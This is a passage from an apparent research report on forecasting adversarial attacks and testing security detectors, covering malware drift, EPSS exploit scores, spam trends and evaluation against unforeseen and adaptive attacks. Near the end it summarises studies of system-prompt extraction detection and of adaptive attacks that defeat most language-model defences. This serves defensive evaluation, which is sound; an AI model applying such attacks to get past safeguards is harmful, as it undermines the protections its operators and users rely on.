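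The instruction pairs stayed the same at a time when many antivirus products relied on features that packing could disguise. If defenders switched to instruction pairs, malware authors would have a reason to start changing them.

A defender can at least check regularly whether each feature still indicates malware. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) checks whether features that were significantly more common in malware during training still are in the following month or quarter. Features that keep switching between being more common in malware and more common in benign software are poor evidence for a forecast, even if the detector as a whole still performs well.

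### Attacks that never enter the record

Records of attacks leave out those that nobody noticed. Suppose attackers send 1,000 malicious items a month and 200 of them use a new trick. If the defender and users notice 90% of the ordinary attacks but only 10% of those with the new trick, the records will contain 720 ordinary attacks and 20 that use the trick. The trick then appears in under 3% of recorded attacks, although 20% of all attacks use it.

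If the trick spreads to 400 attacks the next month, he records 540 ordinary attacks and 40 new ones. The trick now accounts for 40% of all attacks but only 7% of those he records. Recorded attacks have also fallen from 740 to 580, so he may conclude that attackers are giving up. The error is largest for the attacks that get past the detector most often, which are the ones he most needs to forecast.

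Other attacks enter the record late. VirusTotal's first-seen date shows only that a file existed by that day. Raff and Kapoor, who work at the security company CrowdStrike, know of samples that existed for months or years without reaching VirusTotal or any similar service. They also cite a 2016 study in which other antivirus companies sometimes saw a file 100 days before VirusTotal did. A forecast that relies on first-seen dates will therefore tend to place the start of a new attack too late and underestimate how long it went unnoticed.

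Records of spam are incomplete too. A user can add spam that the filter missed by reporting it, but she may just delete it. Few people have tried to correct for such gaps. Singh and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that even the papers on adapting spam filters to drift hadn't directly measured how the features of spam change.

### Labels that arrive late or change

Even when a file is in the record, its label may be wrong at first. Antivirus companies need time to recognise new malware, so their verdicts on VirusTotal can change. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset in December 2016 to give the labels time to settle, citing a study by Miller and co-authors in which scanners' verdicts became stable after about a year.

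Label delay, the time between an item's arrival and when its true class is known, can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose 100 new malicious apps appear in a month and the detector catches 60 of them. At first, scanners recognise only 50 of the 100, including 45 that the detector caught. Its recall seems to be 45/50, or 90%, when it is really 60%. The other 15 apps it caught count as false alarms until they are labelled correctly. Because labels for the most recent months are still incomplete, a chart drawn today can show a decline in recall levelling off even if the decline has continued.

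A defender can wait a year for better labels, but the forecast will then start from year-old attacks. Forecasting sooner means relying on labels that are more likely to identify attacks similar to those scanners already detect.

Pendlebury and colleagues excluded about 13% of the apps in AndroZoo as uncertain because at least one scanner, but fewer than four, had flagged them. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes malware that most scanners miss. If attackers get better at avoiding scanners, more of their malware will fall into the excluded group, and the dataset will contain less evidence of the change.

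Scanners also disagree with one another. *An Analysis of Android Malware* examines 2.47 million malicious Android apps and finds that no two antivirus products both flagged more than 52% of them. Family names are even less certain. Yang and colleagues found that 8,417 samples in the Ember dataset are labeled as a family called "high", apparently because a program misread the verdict "Malicious (High Confidence)".

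The 2023 study of malware families counted 177 families in the Transcendent dataset, while the 2025 comparison of datasets counted 492. The two studies used different software to combine the scanners' verdicts. A defender forecasting how many new families will appear next year could get very different answers from the same apps, depending on the software used to name the families.

### Selective collection in spam and network data

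Companies and researchers see different parts of the same attack. For example, MessageLabs' and McAfee's estimates of PDF spam in July 2007 differed more than tenfold. The companies protected different customers and may also have counted spam differently. If a forecaster combined figures from several companies into one series, a change of source could look like a change in the amount of spam.

Researchers have often had to create their own network intrusion data because companies rarely publish real traffic, which contains private information. Chow and colleagues describe how two widely used collections, from the DARPA tests of 1998 and 1999 and the KDD contest of 1999, contained artefacts of how they were made. For example, if all the simulated attacks come from one laboratory computer, a detector can get an excellent score by recognising that computer's settings. It would then fail on a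 real network even if attackers there used the same methods.

Newer collections have faults too. Chow and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Flood and co-authors that found wrong labels, unclear ground truth and too little variety in benchmark datasets for intrusion detection. Staged attacks are also less useful for forecasting because the people who build the dataset choose which attacks appear and when. A change from one year's collection to the next reflects those choices, so it can't show how real intruders would have responded to a new detector.

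### Changes in legitimate software

A detector can also get worse because legitimate programs change. Yang and colleagues set their detectors to flag no more than about 0.1% of legitimate programs in validation. For the decision trees trained on SOREL-20M, the rate rose to 4.8% in February 2020 (about 180 of 3,703 legitimate programs) and was back at 0.1% in March (about 5 of 3,577). Yang and colleagues suggest that the legitimate programs had changed.

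A defender would have had to raise the detector's threshold to bring the false-positive rate back to 0.1% in February. The detector would then have caught a smaller share of malware even if attackers had changed nothing. If the defender used that drop to estimate how fast attackers adapt, his forecast would be too pessimistic.

Legitimate software doesn't always matter this much. In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow and colleagues gave one detector both malware and legitimate apps from each test month, and another only the malware. The two performed almost equally well, so new legitimate apps contributed little to the decline on Transcendent. Defenders can run the same comparison on their own data before attributing a decline to attackers.

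### Testing before release

Attackers start adapting before an attack begins. *Trident* (2026) cites a study which found that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners such as VirusTotal and revise the code until no scanner flags it. These drafts can enter the record before anyone uses the malware, so a first-seen date may also be earlier than the attack. Developers who run the scanners on their own computers leave no drafts in the record.

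When a malware writer tests her program against scanners before releasing it, the version she releases is one that got past every scanner she tried. A detector similar to those scanners will probably miss that version on the first day, even if the detector catches 95% of the malware in a collection that includes files the industry has known about for months. Past catch rates therefore overstate how well a detector will do against newly released malware.

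If an attacker tests in private, the defender sees only the finished attack. The record may then show a sudden jump from one version to the next, even though she made many small changes in between. Her discarded drafts would show which changes she tried first and how much effort she was willing to spend. The defender needs that information to estimate how hard it is for her to change an attack.

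## Which aspects of future attacks have been forecast successfully?

Some things a defender may want to know about future attacks are much easier to forecast than what the attacks will look like, which is hard to predict without seeing the attacker's discarded drafts. The best evidence comes from a public system that estimates every day which software flaws attackers will use in the next month.

### Four things to forecast

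A defender might try to forecast any of these:

- how many attacks will occur, for example so that a bank can decide how many people to hire to deal with them
- which weaknesses attackers will exploit, such as which flaws in a company's software
- which known methods they will reuse, such as padding spam with ordinary words
- the exact distribution of features in future attacks, P(X|Y)

The 2014 claim by Biggio and colleagues is about the distribution of the data. A defender who can't forecast that distribution at all can still forecast the number of attacks very well.

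Suppose that criminals set up 1,000 phishing sites (fake log-in pages that steal passwords) every week, each at a new address, and abandon them within days. A forecast of 1,000 sites for next week will be correct, but a filter that blocks every address seen so far will catch none of them. If legitimate traffic is also constant, the proportion of phishing, P(Y), stays the same, while the distribution of phishing addresses, P(X|Y), changes every week.

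The total number of sites that criminals run is stable because it depends on things that change slowly, such as how many criminals there are and how many hours they work. The sites' addresses are cheap to replace, and criminals replace them because defenders block them. A forecast of the total also gives criminals little reason to change what they do, since knowing that there will be 1,000 sites doesn't help defenders block a particular one. If defenders could forecast next week's addresses, they would block them all, and the criminals would pick others.

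Totals can also jump. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 severe software flaws in June 2026. That was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that can find such flaws by itself. A forecaster who extrapolated from the old record would have predicted far too few. However, these are disclosures, not attacks, and many came from companies looking for bugs to fix.

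### Which flaws will attackers exploit?

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and each published one gets a CVE number in a public catalogue. Few organisations can fix all of their vulnerabilities promptly, so many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10, to decide what to fix first. But attackers never use most of the severe ones.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first version, which covered the next twelve months and was simple enough to calculate in a spreadsheet. EPSS has used machine learning since 2022.

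According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), EPSS's inputs include the software's vendor, the vulnerability's age, words in its description, its CVSS ratings, online mentions of it, and any public exploit code (a program that uses the flaw). The developers train the model on such information and on records of whether sensors later detected anyone exploiting the vulnerability. Version 3, described in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), used 6.4 million observed exploit attempts. It had 1,477 variables, as *SecScore* (2024) notes, and used XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. EPSS recalculates every score daily with new information.

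Empirical Security, the company that now produces the EPSS scores, published a test of version 4 in *Introducing EPSS v4*. The test compared the common rule of fixing everything that CVSS rates 7 or higher with an EPSS cutoff chosen to give about the same coverage. Coverage is the developers' word for recall, here the share of exploited vulnerabilities that a rule would have fixed.

| Rule | Share of vulnerabilities to fix | Precision | Coverage |
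|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or higher | 50.7% | 6% | 74.6% |
| EPSS version 4 | 6% | 47% | about the same |

These figures imply that attackers exploited about 400 of every 10,000 vulnerabilities within the month. Following the CVSS rule meant fixing about 5,070 vulnerabilities to cover about 300 of the exploited ones, while EPSS covered nearly as many with 600 fixes. About 4% of randomly chosen vulnerabilities would have been exploited, so CVSS was only slightly better than chance.

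The current version, V5, came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives a single score for how well the model ranks exploited vulnerabilities above the others, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.025. On data from 4 May 2026, V5 scored 0.633 and V4 scored 0.514. The announcement doesn't give V5's precision or coverage at any cutoff, so V4's figures are the best guide to those. Both tests come from the developer, and the V5 test predates June's record number of disclosures.

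### How much of this is foresight?

CVSS is a weak baseline because it isn't designed to predict exploitation. A stronger baseline would be the assumption that attackers will keep exploiting whatever they exploited last month. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* comes closer to this test by comparing EPSS with the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and finds that EPSS does considerably better. But KEV is very selective. CISA added 122 vulnerabilities in the six months to March 2026, while EPSS's sensors recorded exploitation of about 12,000 a month in 2025.

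The developers accept that a defender doesn't need to forecast attacks that are already visible. In Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation*, they describe a commercial model that adds live observations of attacks, among many other signals. According to the firm's *Performance* page, the top 2% of that model's ranking covered 75% of exploited vulnerabilities between January and May 2026, with a precision of about 90%. EPSS version 4 needed the top 6% of its ranking for similar coverage. The periods and inputs differ, but the gap suggests that much of the predictable exploitation is already under way.

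EPSS may give little warning of new attacks. Nucleus Security's *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* followed 22 of the 122 vulnerabilities that CISA had added to KEV. The median change in EPSS score was 121 times larger after the listing than before it, so for these vulnerabilities the score mostly reacted to public confirmation of an attack. The sample is small, comes from a security vendor, and includes only exploited vulnerabilities, so it can't show how EPSS performs overall. It does show that a good average can hide late warnings in the cases that matter most to a defender.

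Nor can a defender safely stretch a 30-day forecast into a longer one. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) converts a 30-day probability p into a probability for the year with the formula

1 − (1 − p)^(365/30)

With p = 5%, the formula gives 46% for the year. It assumes that exploitation in each month is independent of other months and equally likely. But if a group of vulnerabilities all score 5% because attackers exploit the same one in twenty every month and never exploit the rest, the correct figure for the year is still 5%. Real vulnerabilities probably fall between these two cases, since Empirical Security says that exploitation can stop for months and then resume without warning.

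### Could attackers respond to the scores?

Anyone can download the scores, including attackers. An attacker might avoid vulnerabilities with high scores because defenders will fix those first, or seek them out because other attackers have found them worthwhile.

Suppose two vulnerabilities each affect 10,000 computers. One has a high score and public exploit code, and defenders have fixed it on 8,000 of them. The other has a low score and no exploit code, and defenders have fixed it on only 2,000. An attacker can reach 2,000 computers with a ready-made program or 8,000 with one she has to write. If the extra 6,000 aren't worth the work, she uses the first vulnerability, and the high score correctly predicts the attack even though she has read it. In spam filtering, by contrast, a small change of wording can be enough to defeat a forecast.

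An attacker could also tamper with the inputs to EPSS. Since public exploit code and online mentions affect the scores, she could publish fake exploit code for a harmless flaw so that defenders waste time on it. *SecScore* lists the integrity of the input data among the concerns about EPSS.

If attackers have responded to the forecasts, they haven't made them useless so far. The developers have published daily scores since January 2021, and over 100 companies build them into their products. Version 3 lost accuracy only slowly and slightly in two years of use, according to Empirical Security. Each new version also learns from attacks that took place while earlier scores were public, so its training data already reflect some of any response. But nobody can tell from this how many attackers look at the scores, and more might do so if more defenders relied on them.

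### Do attackers adapt in regular ways?

EPSS forecasts what attackers will target, whereas Richard Colbaugh and Kristin Glass of Sandia National Laboratories tried to forecast how attacks themselves would change. In *Proactive Defense for Evolving Cyber Threats* (2011), they conjectured that when attackers and defenders adapt to each other, their behaviour develops patterns that a defender can use. They acknowledged work by Farmer and co-authors suggesting that players who only react to each other in games like rock-paper-scissors become unpredictable. But according to Colbaugh and Glass's own analysis, many kinds of forward-looking learning lead to predictable behaviour. A trend over several years can be regular even when a rational player can't learn to predict each move.

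Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012), in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, looked for trends in about 128,000 e-mails from 1999 to 2006. They reduced each message's counts of 250,000 words to 20 features, then averaged each feature by quarter for spam and for legitimate mail. Between January 2001 and July 2003, the spam average for the feature they plotted moved almost steadily towards the legitimate average, which hardly changed. They report that the other features behaved similarly.

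*Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense*, a later set of slides by Colbaugh, Glass and Zage (2013), extended this to six datasets, two each of spam, phishing and malware. The slides tracked the five most significant features in each dataset. In 28 of the 30 cases, the feature's average among malicious examples moved towards its average among harmless ones. If the direction were random, about 15 would have done so.

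This is evidence that adaptation has some pattern, but it's weaker than 28 out of 30 sounds. Features from the same dataset can move together, so these aren't 30 independent tests. If the researchers chose features that separated the two classes well at the start, even random changes would tend to narrow the gap. A defender also can't tell from the direction of a change how far it will go.

### A spam filter that prepares for the trend

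Colbaugh and colleagues built the expected movement into a spam filter in 2012. The filter's weights w and the attacker's shift a come from the problem

min over w, max over a of [ −α‖a‖³ + β‖w‖³ + Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, w·(xᵢ + a)) ]

Here xᵢ is an old message reduced to 20 numbers, and yᵢ is its label. The attacker chooses the shift a that causes the most errors, and the defender chooses the weights that do best against it. The terms with α and β penalize large shifts and large weights, as in Brückner and colleagues' game. This attacker is very simplified, since it moves all messages in the same direction by the same amount. As printed, the formula moves even the legitimate messages.

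A spam filter trained once, on the 1,000 oldest spam messages and the 1,000 oldest legitimate ones, lost almost no accuracy when tested on the next four years of mail. The accuracy of a naive Bayes filter trained on the same messages fell substantially.

Four years is a long time for a filter to last without retraining, but the baseline was easy to beat because a real naive Bayes filter would have been updated. The two filters also differed in more than the attacker model. To test whether forecasting the shift helped, the researchers needed to compare their filter with one that had the same 20 features and loss but assumed no shift. The spammers weren't responding to the new filter, since they had written all the mail years before it existed.

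### Knowing the method without the details

In another experiment, Colbaugh and Glass assumed that the defender knows which method spammers will use next but not how they will carry it out. They used the same mailing-list collection as Dalvi and colleagues. The simulated spammers added words typical of legitimate mail. The defender generated imitations of this spam and trained on them together with real messages.

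The test had 468 spam messages, half of them disguised. Ordinary naive Bayes caught 215, none of them disguised. The filter trained on imitations caught 428, and each filter blocked only 2 of 526 legitimate messages. In this test, a rough forecast was nearly as useful as the detailed knowledge in Dalvi and colleagues' experiment. But the researchers supplied the forecast themselves by specifying in advance which method the spammers would use. The test didn't involve forecasting over any real period of time, and the simulated spammers didn't react to the new filter.

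Colbaugh and Glass also tested whether old attacks help a detector recognise a different kind of attack. Using network connections from the 1999 KDD contest data, they trained a detector on one type of intrusion plus 2 to 60 connections that included both another type and normal traffic. It outperformed a standard classifier, and its lead was largest when it had the fewest new examples. Some of that lead may come from four features that the researchers had marked by hand as signs of normal or malicious traffic. The KDD data also has known artefacts, so the result is weak evidence about real intruders. The detector needs at least one example of the new attack, so it cannot forecast that attack before it begins.

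### Warnings from social media

Colbaugh and colleagues' 2012 paper also covers politically motivated denial-of-service attacks, in which people flood a website with traffic, often after discussing the attack online. They collected 20 past events: seven attacks, six natural disruptions such as earthquakes, and seven periods when people talked about attacking US government sites but no attack succeeded. A classifier then used the spread of relevant blog posts to separate the attacks from the other events.

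Using blog posts up to one week before each attack, a classifier labeled all 20 events correctly. With posts up to two weeks before, it labeled 19 correctly. Always answering "no attack" would have been right for 13 of the 20. The most useful predictor was the number of separate blogger communities that had started discussing the topic.

This study successfully forecast, one or two weeks ahead, whether an attack would happen. But the researchers chose the events and already knew the dates, whereas a real forecaster would have to watch every dispute continuously and would have many more chances to raise a false alarm. The organisers also didn't know that anyone was using their posts as a warning. Even if they had known, they couldn't easily have hidden, because they need publicity to recruit participants, unlike a criminal who rents a botnet.

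### Forecasting the next malware variant

Malware variants are harder to forecast because the defender has to predict their features. Stokes, Seifert and colleagues (2020) observe that malware families change at different speeds, depending on how many resources the group behind each family devotes to it. A defender might therefore forecast that a well-funded family will change quickly, without knowing how it will change.

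Howard, Pfeffer and colleagues (2017) went further in *Predicting Signatures of Future Malware Variants* and tried to predict the variants themselves. They used deep learning to find patterns in how malware had evolved and added the predicted variants to a detector as a "vaccine". According to a description of a related patented method, MTEC's *Cyber vaccine and predictive-malware-defense methods and systems*, the system extracts features from malicious and harmless items, groups the malicious ones into families, learns how each family changes, predicts the features of later versions, and adds these to the detector's training data.

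For example, if three successive versions of a program contact 10, 12 and 14 web addresses, the system might predict a version that contacts 16. The defender adds an artificial example with that feature before any such program exists. The example only has to be a plausible list of features, so the defender doesn't have to produce working malware.

To show that such a forecast works, a researcher would have to show that a detector trained with the predicted examples outperforms both the old detector and one trained with randomly changed artificial examples on malware from a later period. The second comparison is needed because adding random changes can also make a detector more tolerant of variation. The method also needs earlier samples from the same malware family, so it might have helped with Airpush but not with the first samples of Dnotua.

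Even a forecast that passes this test on old malware may fail in use, because the developers of the old samples didn't have the vaccinated detector to test against. A developer who tests her drafts against it won't release the variant it predicted. The forecast may still be useful because it makes her do more work.

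## How can a detector be tested against attacks that have not happened yet?

A defender who can't forecast the next attack can still measure how a detector would perform if a particular attack occurred. Cross-validation uses only attacks the defender has already collected, and even time-ordered testing covers only changes attackers have already made. To go further, the defender has to invent attacks or leave some known ones out of the training data.

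### What-if evaluation

In their 2014 paper on pattern classifiers, Biggio and colleagues set out a general procedure for what-if evaluation. The designer starts with a threat model:

- **Goal.** A spammer may want as much spam as possible to get through, whereas an impostor may want a door lock to mistake her for one particular employee.
- **Knowledge.** The attacker may know the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the fitted detector's parameters, or the detector's answers to items she submits. The designer decides which of these to assume.
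- **Capability.** She may be able to alter incoming items, training data or both. The designer sets how many items she controls, which features she can change, and by how much.

He then works out which attack serves the goal best within these limits, on the assumption that the attacker is rational. Since an attacker may manipulate only some of the items in a class, Biggio and colleagues describe each class as a mixture:

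P(X|Y) = P(X|Y, A = yes) · P(A = yes|Y) + P(X|Y, A = no) · P(A = no|Y)

Here A records whether an attacker has manipulated the item. Unmanipulated items still follow the stationarity assumption, so the designer can draw them from the data he has. He rarely has a formula for manipulated items, so he simulates a set of them and draws from that set.

To build a test set, a program picks a class for each item, picks whether the item is manipulated, and then draws an example from the matching collection. If the attack affects training, the designer builds the training set the same way. The designer then measures the detector's performance, makes the attack stronger, and measures again.

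In the threshold example, the strength of the attack is how many points attackers can take off a score. With the threshold at 5, the catch rate is 50% in an ordinary test, but in a what-if test it falls to zero as the strength rises to five points.

### Spam, fingerprints and network traffic

Biggio and colleagues applied the procedure to three systems. In the spam test, they compared eight models, using either a support vector machine or logistic regression with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words as features. They trained each model on 10,000 e-mails from a public collection and tested it on the next 10,000. The score was the share of spam caught, averaged over settings that block up to 10% of legitimate mail. Without an attack, the models did about equally well, so an ordinary test gives a designer little reason to prefer any of them.

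The simulated spammer knew the weight of every word and could add or disguise a limited number of words in each message. As the limit rose, the models got worse at very different rates. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every limit, perhaps because it spread its decisions over more words. But every model failed completely once the spammer could change somewhere between 30 and 50 words. The simulation altered lists of features instead of actual messages, so it doesn't show whether a message with 50 changed words would still work as an advertisement.

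In the biometric test, Biggio and colleagues showed that an impostor can fool a system that checks both a fingerprint and a face by faking only one of them, contrary to a common belief. They used matching scores from 517 people and set the system to accept 90% of genuine users, a setting at which it accepted 0.1% of impostors. That rate rose to 10% when the impostor had a perfect copy of the victim's face, and to about 70% with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. The system combines the evidence from both checks, so a very good match on one can outweigh a poor match on the other.

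Biggio and colleagues simulated fakes, rather than making them, by replacing the impostor's score on one check with a genuine user's score. This assumes a perfect copy, which they note may be too pessimistic. With actual fakes, the rate at which the system accepts impostors probably lies between 0.1% and 70%, depending on how good the fakes are. Even so, the test shows that adding a second check does not by itself make the system safe.

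The third system learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm about anything else. The designer must choose a setting, γ, that controls how closely the model follows individual training packets. With clean training data, γ = 0.5 did slightly better than γ = 0.01. Biggio and colleagues then simulated a poisoning attack, in which the attacker adds to the training data harmless packets that resemble her later intrusions.

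When these made up only about 1% of the training data, or roughly 200 packets, γ = 0.5 was already the worse choice. With γ = 0.01, performance hardly changed until their share passed 30%. The test used only 205 malicious packets, all from attacks on web servers, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

### Results that depend on an "if"

These numbers don't predict what attackers will do. The spam test shows what would happen if a spammer knew the filter's weights and changed 40 words per message, but not how many spammers will do so. In the mixture formula, the missing information is the share of spam that is manipulated. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unmanipulated spam and 20% of manipulated spam. If spammers manipulate a tenth of their messages, it catches 83% overall, and if they manipulate 80% of them, it catches 34%. The test can measure the two detection rates, but the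 designer has to supply the share. In the spam and biometric tests, Biggio and colleagues assumed that attackers manipulate every malicious item.

A designer can often make a good decision without knowing the share. Without an attack, logistic regression with 20,000 words was about as good as the other models, and it was better at every attack strength, so he can choose it whatever he expects spammers to do. Choosing γ = 0.01 takes some judgement, because it is slightly worse if nobody poisons the data, but the loss is so small that even a modest chance of poisoning would justify the choice.

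The bigger problem is that the test covers only attacks its designer imagined. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, a paper from 2022, describes a threat model as a set N(x), which contains every version of item x that the attacker could produce. The detector's risk is its average loss when she always picks the worst version:

risk = average of max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y)

An attacker is unforeseen, in the paper's terms, if she can produce everything the designer allowed for and more. Her worst attack is at least as damaging as the worst one he considered, so his estimate of the detector's worst-case performance is either correct or too optimistic. If he overestimates the attacker, as he may by assuming perfect fingerprint copies, the estimate is too pessimistic.

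Image spam shows how a sensible guess about the next attack can be wrong. In their chapter on support vector machines, Biggio and colleagues suggest that spammers would have responded to filters that examine the visual properties of images by imitating legitimate images. That would have required more colours and elements, making the files larger and more expensive to send, which is a useful argument for such filters. But spammers moved to PDF files instead, and a test that altered only the colours and shapes in images would have given no warning of that.

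### Withholding whole types of attack

A designer can't test a detector on attacks that nobody has thought of, but can imitate the situation by withholding a known type of attack until the test. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) develops such a test for image classifiers. These aren't security detectors, though the paper gives ad blockers as a practical case, since advertisers alter the pixels of their ads to get past them.

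Most research on attacked images allows the attacker to change each pixel by a small amount, and developers train classifiers on images altered in exactly that way. Kang and colleagues added attacks that look quite different, such as simulated snow, fog, and patterns of stripes. They kept six types out of training altogether. For each withheld attack, they calculated

score = 100 · Σₖ (accuracy at strength k) / Σₖ (best accuracy at strength k after training on that attack)

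Each sum covers six attack strengths. A score of 100 means the classifier does as well as one whose developers knew the attack in advance. The table shows how classifiers did when trained against stronger and stronger versions of the small-pixel-change attack.

| Largest pixel change in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score on the attack used in training | Average score on six withheld attacks |
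|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some training against the known attack also helped against attacks withheld from training. Past a certain point, however, more training improved the score on the known attack and lowered it on the withheld ones, so a developer who tested only the known attack would have chosen the wrong classifier. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell, which may explain part of the decline. It can't explain all of it, because another classifier, trained against a different limit on pixel changes, was 76.8% accurate on unaltered images and still averaged 50.7 on the withheld attacks.

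A 2023 revision of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, increased the number of unusual attacks to nineteen, eighteen of them new. Eight form the main test, and developers may use the other eleven to tune their defences. The two sets are separate because an attack is no longer unforeseen once someone has adjusted a defence to it. The revision also replaced the score above with plain accuracy, averaged over the eight attacks.

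| Classifier | Unaltered images | Small pixel changes | Eight withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained against small pixel changes | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |

ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer and larger classifier, got every image wrong under the standard attack but did almost twice as well on the withheld attacks as the classifier trained to resist small pixel changes. This shows that testing a classifier on a familiar attack is a poor substitute for testing it on unfamiliar ones. It doesn't show that training against small pixel changes is useless, because the two classifiers also differ in size and training data.

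### Does the same gap occur in intrusion detection?

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) studies network intrusion detection and defines a zero-day attack as one from a family that is missing from the training data. Zaro had planned to imitate such attacks by altering known ones, and included withheld families only to check that the imitations behaved like new attacks. The two behaved very differently, and the paper became a study of that difference.

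Zaro trained four detectors on a corrected version of a widely used network traffic dataset and set each to raise a false alarm on about 1% of legitimate connections. All four caught at least 99.9% of ordinary attacks from known families. Zaro then altered these attacks, changing only the 42 of 82 features that an attacker controls, such as the size and timing of the packets she sends. The detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of the attacks under the strongest alterations that stayed within realistic limits.

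For the other test, Zaro removed each of six attack families from the training data in turn, retrained the detectors and measured how much of the missing family they caught. On average, a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) caught 76.2%, the tree-based method XGBoost caught 40.2%, and two neural networks caught 25.8% and 22.8%. The gap between the two tests was 24 to 72 percentage points. It also appeared in a second collection of traffic and remained when Zaro trained three of the detectors on earlier traffic and tested them on later traffic.

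The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The average counts every family equally, although the smallest had only 32 connections in each test and the largest had 5,000. Both collections also contain staged attacks, which have the problems described earlier. But the comparison used the same detectors, data and false-alarm rate throughout, so those problems can't easily explain why the detectors did so much worse on missing families.

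### How new is a withheld attack?

Other tests have gone much better. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) introduces AdvGuard, which detects attempts to make a language model reveal its hidden instructions. When four attack families were withheld one at a time, AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks in the withheld family and raised no false alarms. *PP3D* (2025) describes a detector for web pages that trick visitors, for example into downloading fake software. The detector caught at least 99% of the pages in each of ten withheld campaigns, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

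These results are compatible with Zaro's because the tests differ greatly in how new the withheld attacks are to the detector. All four families in the AdvGuard test are ways of extracting hidden instructions, and the withheld campaigns in *PP3D* belong to known categories of deception. A new fake-software page may look different from earlier ones but still have much in common with them. In Zaro's test, by contrast, a detector might have to recognise password guessing after training on floods of traffic.

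Two studies each show, within a single experiment, that a detector does worse on new attacks that are less like those it was trained on. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) trained a text-message filter on two ways of disguising spam and tested it on seven others. Five of the seven alter characters or words in much the same way as one of the training attacks. The other two exploit how computers encode and display text, for example by using identical-looking letters from another alphabet, and the filter did much worse on these. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) tested a detector of manipulated images. After training on one attack, it averaged 99.8% accuracy on others that use similar mathematics, but its F1 score was only 84.4% on an attack of a distinctly different kind.

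The malware detectors in Chow and colleagues' study also caught some unfamiliar families and missed others. A test's designer can therefore get nearly any result by choosing how to define an attack type. If the types are narrow, every type withheld from training has close relatives in the training data. An average over types can also hide a type that the detector misses, and attackers will prefer that type once they find it.

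Testing a detector on several withheld attacks gives better evidence of how well it handles surprises than testing it on a single simulated attack. But even the most different withheld attack was already known to somebody, and the designer still can't tell whether the next real attack will be more or less surprising than the withheld ones.

### Attackers who know the defence

A test can also be misleading because its attacks are too weak. Suppose a filter blocks all 1,000 messages on a published list of attacks. It may have learned something that applies to other attacks, or it may recognise only the messages on the list. An attacker who knows how the filter works won't send those messages, so the designer needs to test the filter with an adaptive attack, which is one designed to beat that particular defence.

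In Biggio and colleagues' spam test, the simulated spammer calculated her changes from each model's own weights. If the researchers had altered one set of messages to evade a single model and reused it on the other seven, those seven would probably have looked safer than they were.

Adaptive evaluation became standard in research on image classifiers after published defences repeatedly failed. Tramèr and co-authors (2020) and other groups showed that variants of simple, known attacks often broke these defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers neglected this lesson when they turned to language models. Developers often tested defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs that they hadn't adapted to the defence and ran with little computing power.

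Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent language-model defences with adaptive attacks and got past most of them over 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had found attack success rates near zero. A rate near zero on a fixed list of attacks is therefore very weak evidence of security. The benchmarks differed between defences, so the results can't be used to rank them.

A test's result also depends on what the attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who have the whole model, those who can submit items and see the model's numerical scores, and those who see only its final answer. They also recommend including human attackers, because skilled people still regularly find weaknesses in language models that automated methods miss.

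An adaptive attack that fails doesn't prove that a detector is secure, since a better attack might succeed. For some detectors, a researcher can determine within stated limits whether a better attack exists. Zaro used an exact search to look for the best possible alteration against the two tree-based detectors, and the search confirmed the scores from the ordinary attacks. No such search can cover every message someone might write to a language model.

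Testing against a very strong attacker also makes it harder to compare imperfect detectors. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. That makes sense for testing a claim of security, but a spammer stops when an attack costs more than it earns. In the threshold example, an attacker who can make unlimited changes gets past every threshold, so a test that assumed such an attacker would score them all at zero. Yet when attackers can make only three points of change, a threshold of 5 catches four times as much as one of 6.5. Nasr and colleagues leave attacks that need fewer resources for later work, but these may matter more to a defender who has to choose between imperfect detectors.

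### What a test report should state

A reader can use a test result only if she knows which attacks it covers. A good report would state at least the following:

- **The threat model.** This includes what the attacker wants, what she knows about the detector, and which changes she can make. The report should also state whether the tester produced working attacks or only altered their features, since some altered features may correspond to nothing an attacker could send.
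- **Performance at each attack strength.** The results should start with no attack at all and continue until the detector fails or the changes become unrealistic. The false-positive rate belongs next to every detection rate, because a detector that blocks everything also stops every attack.
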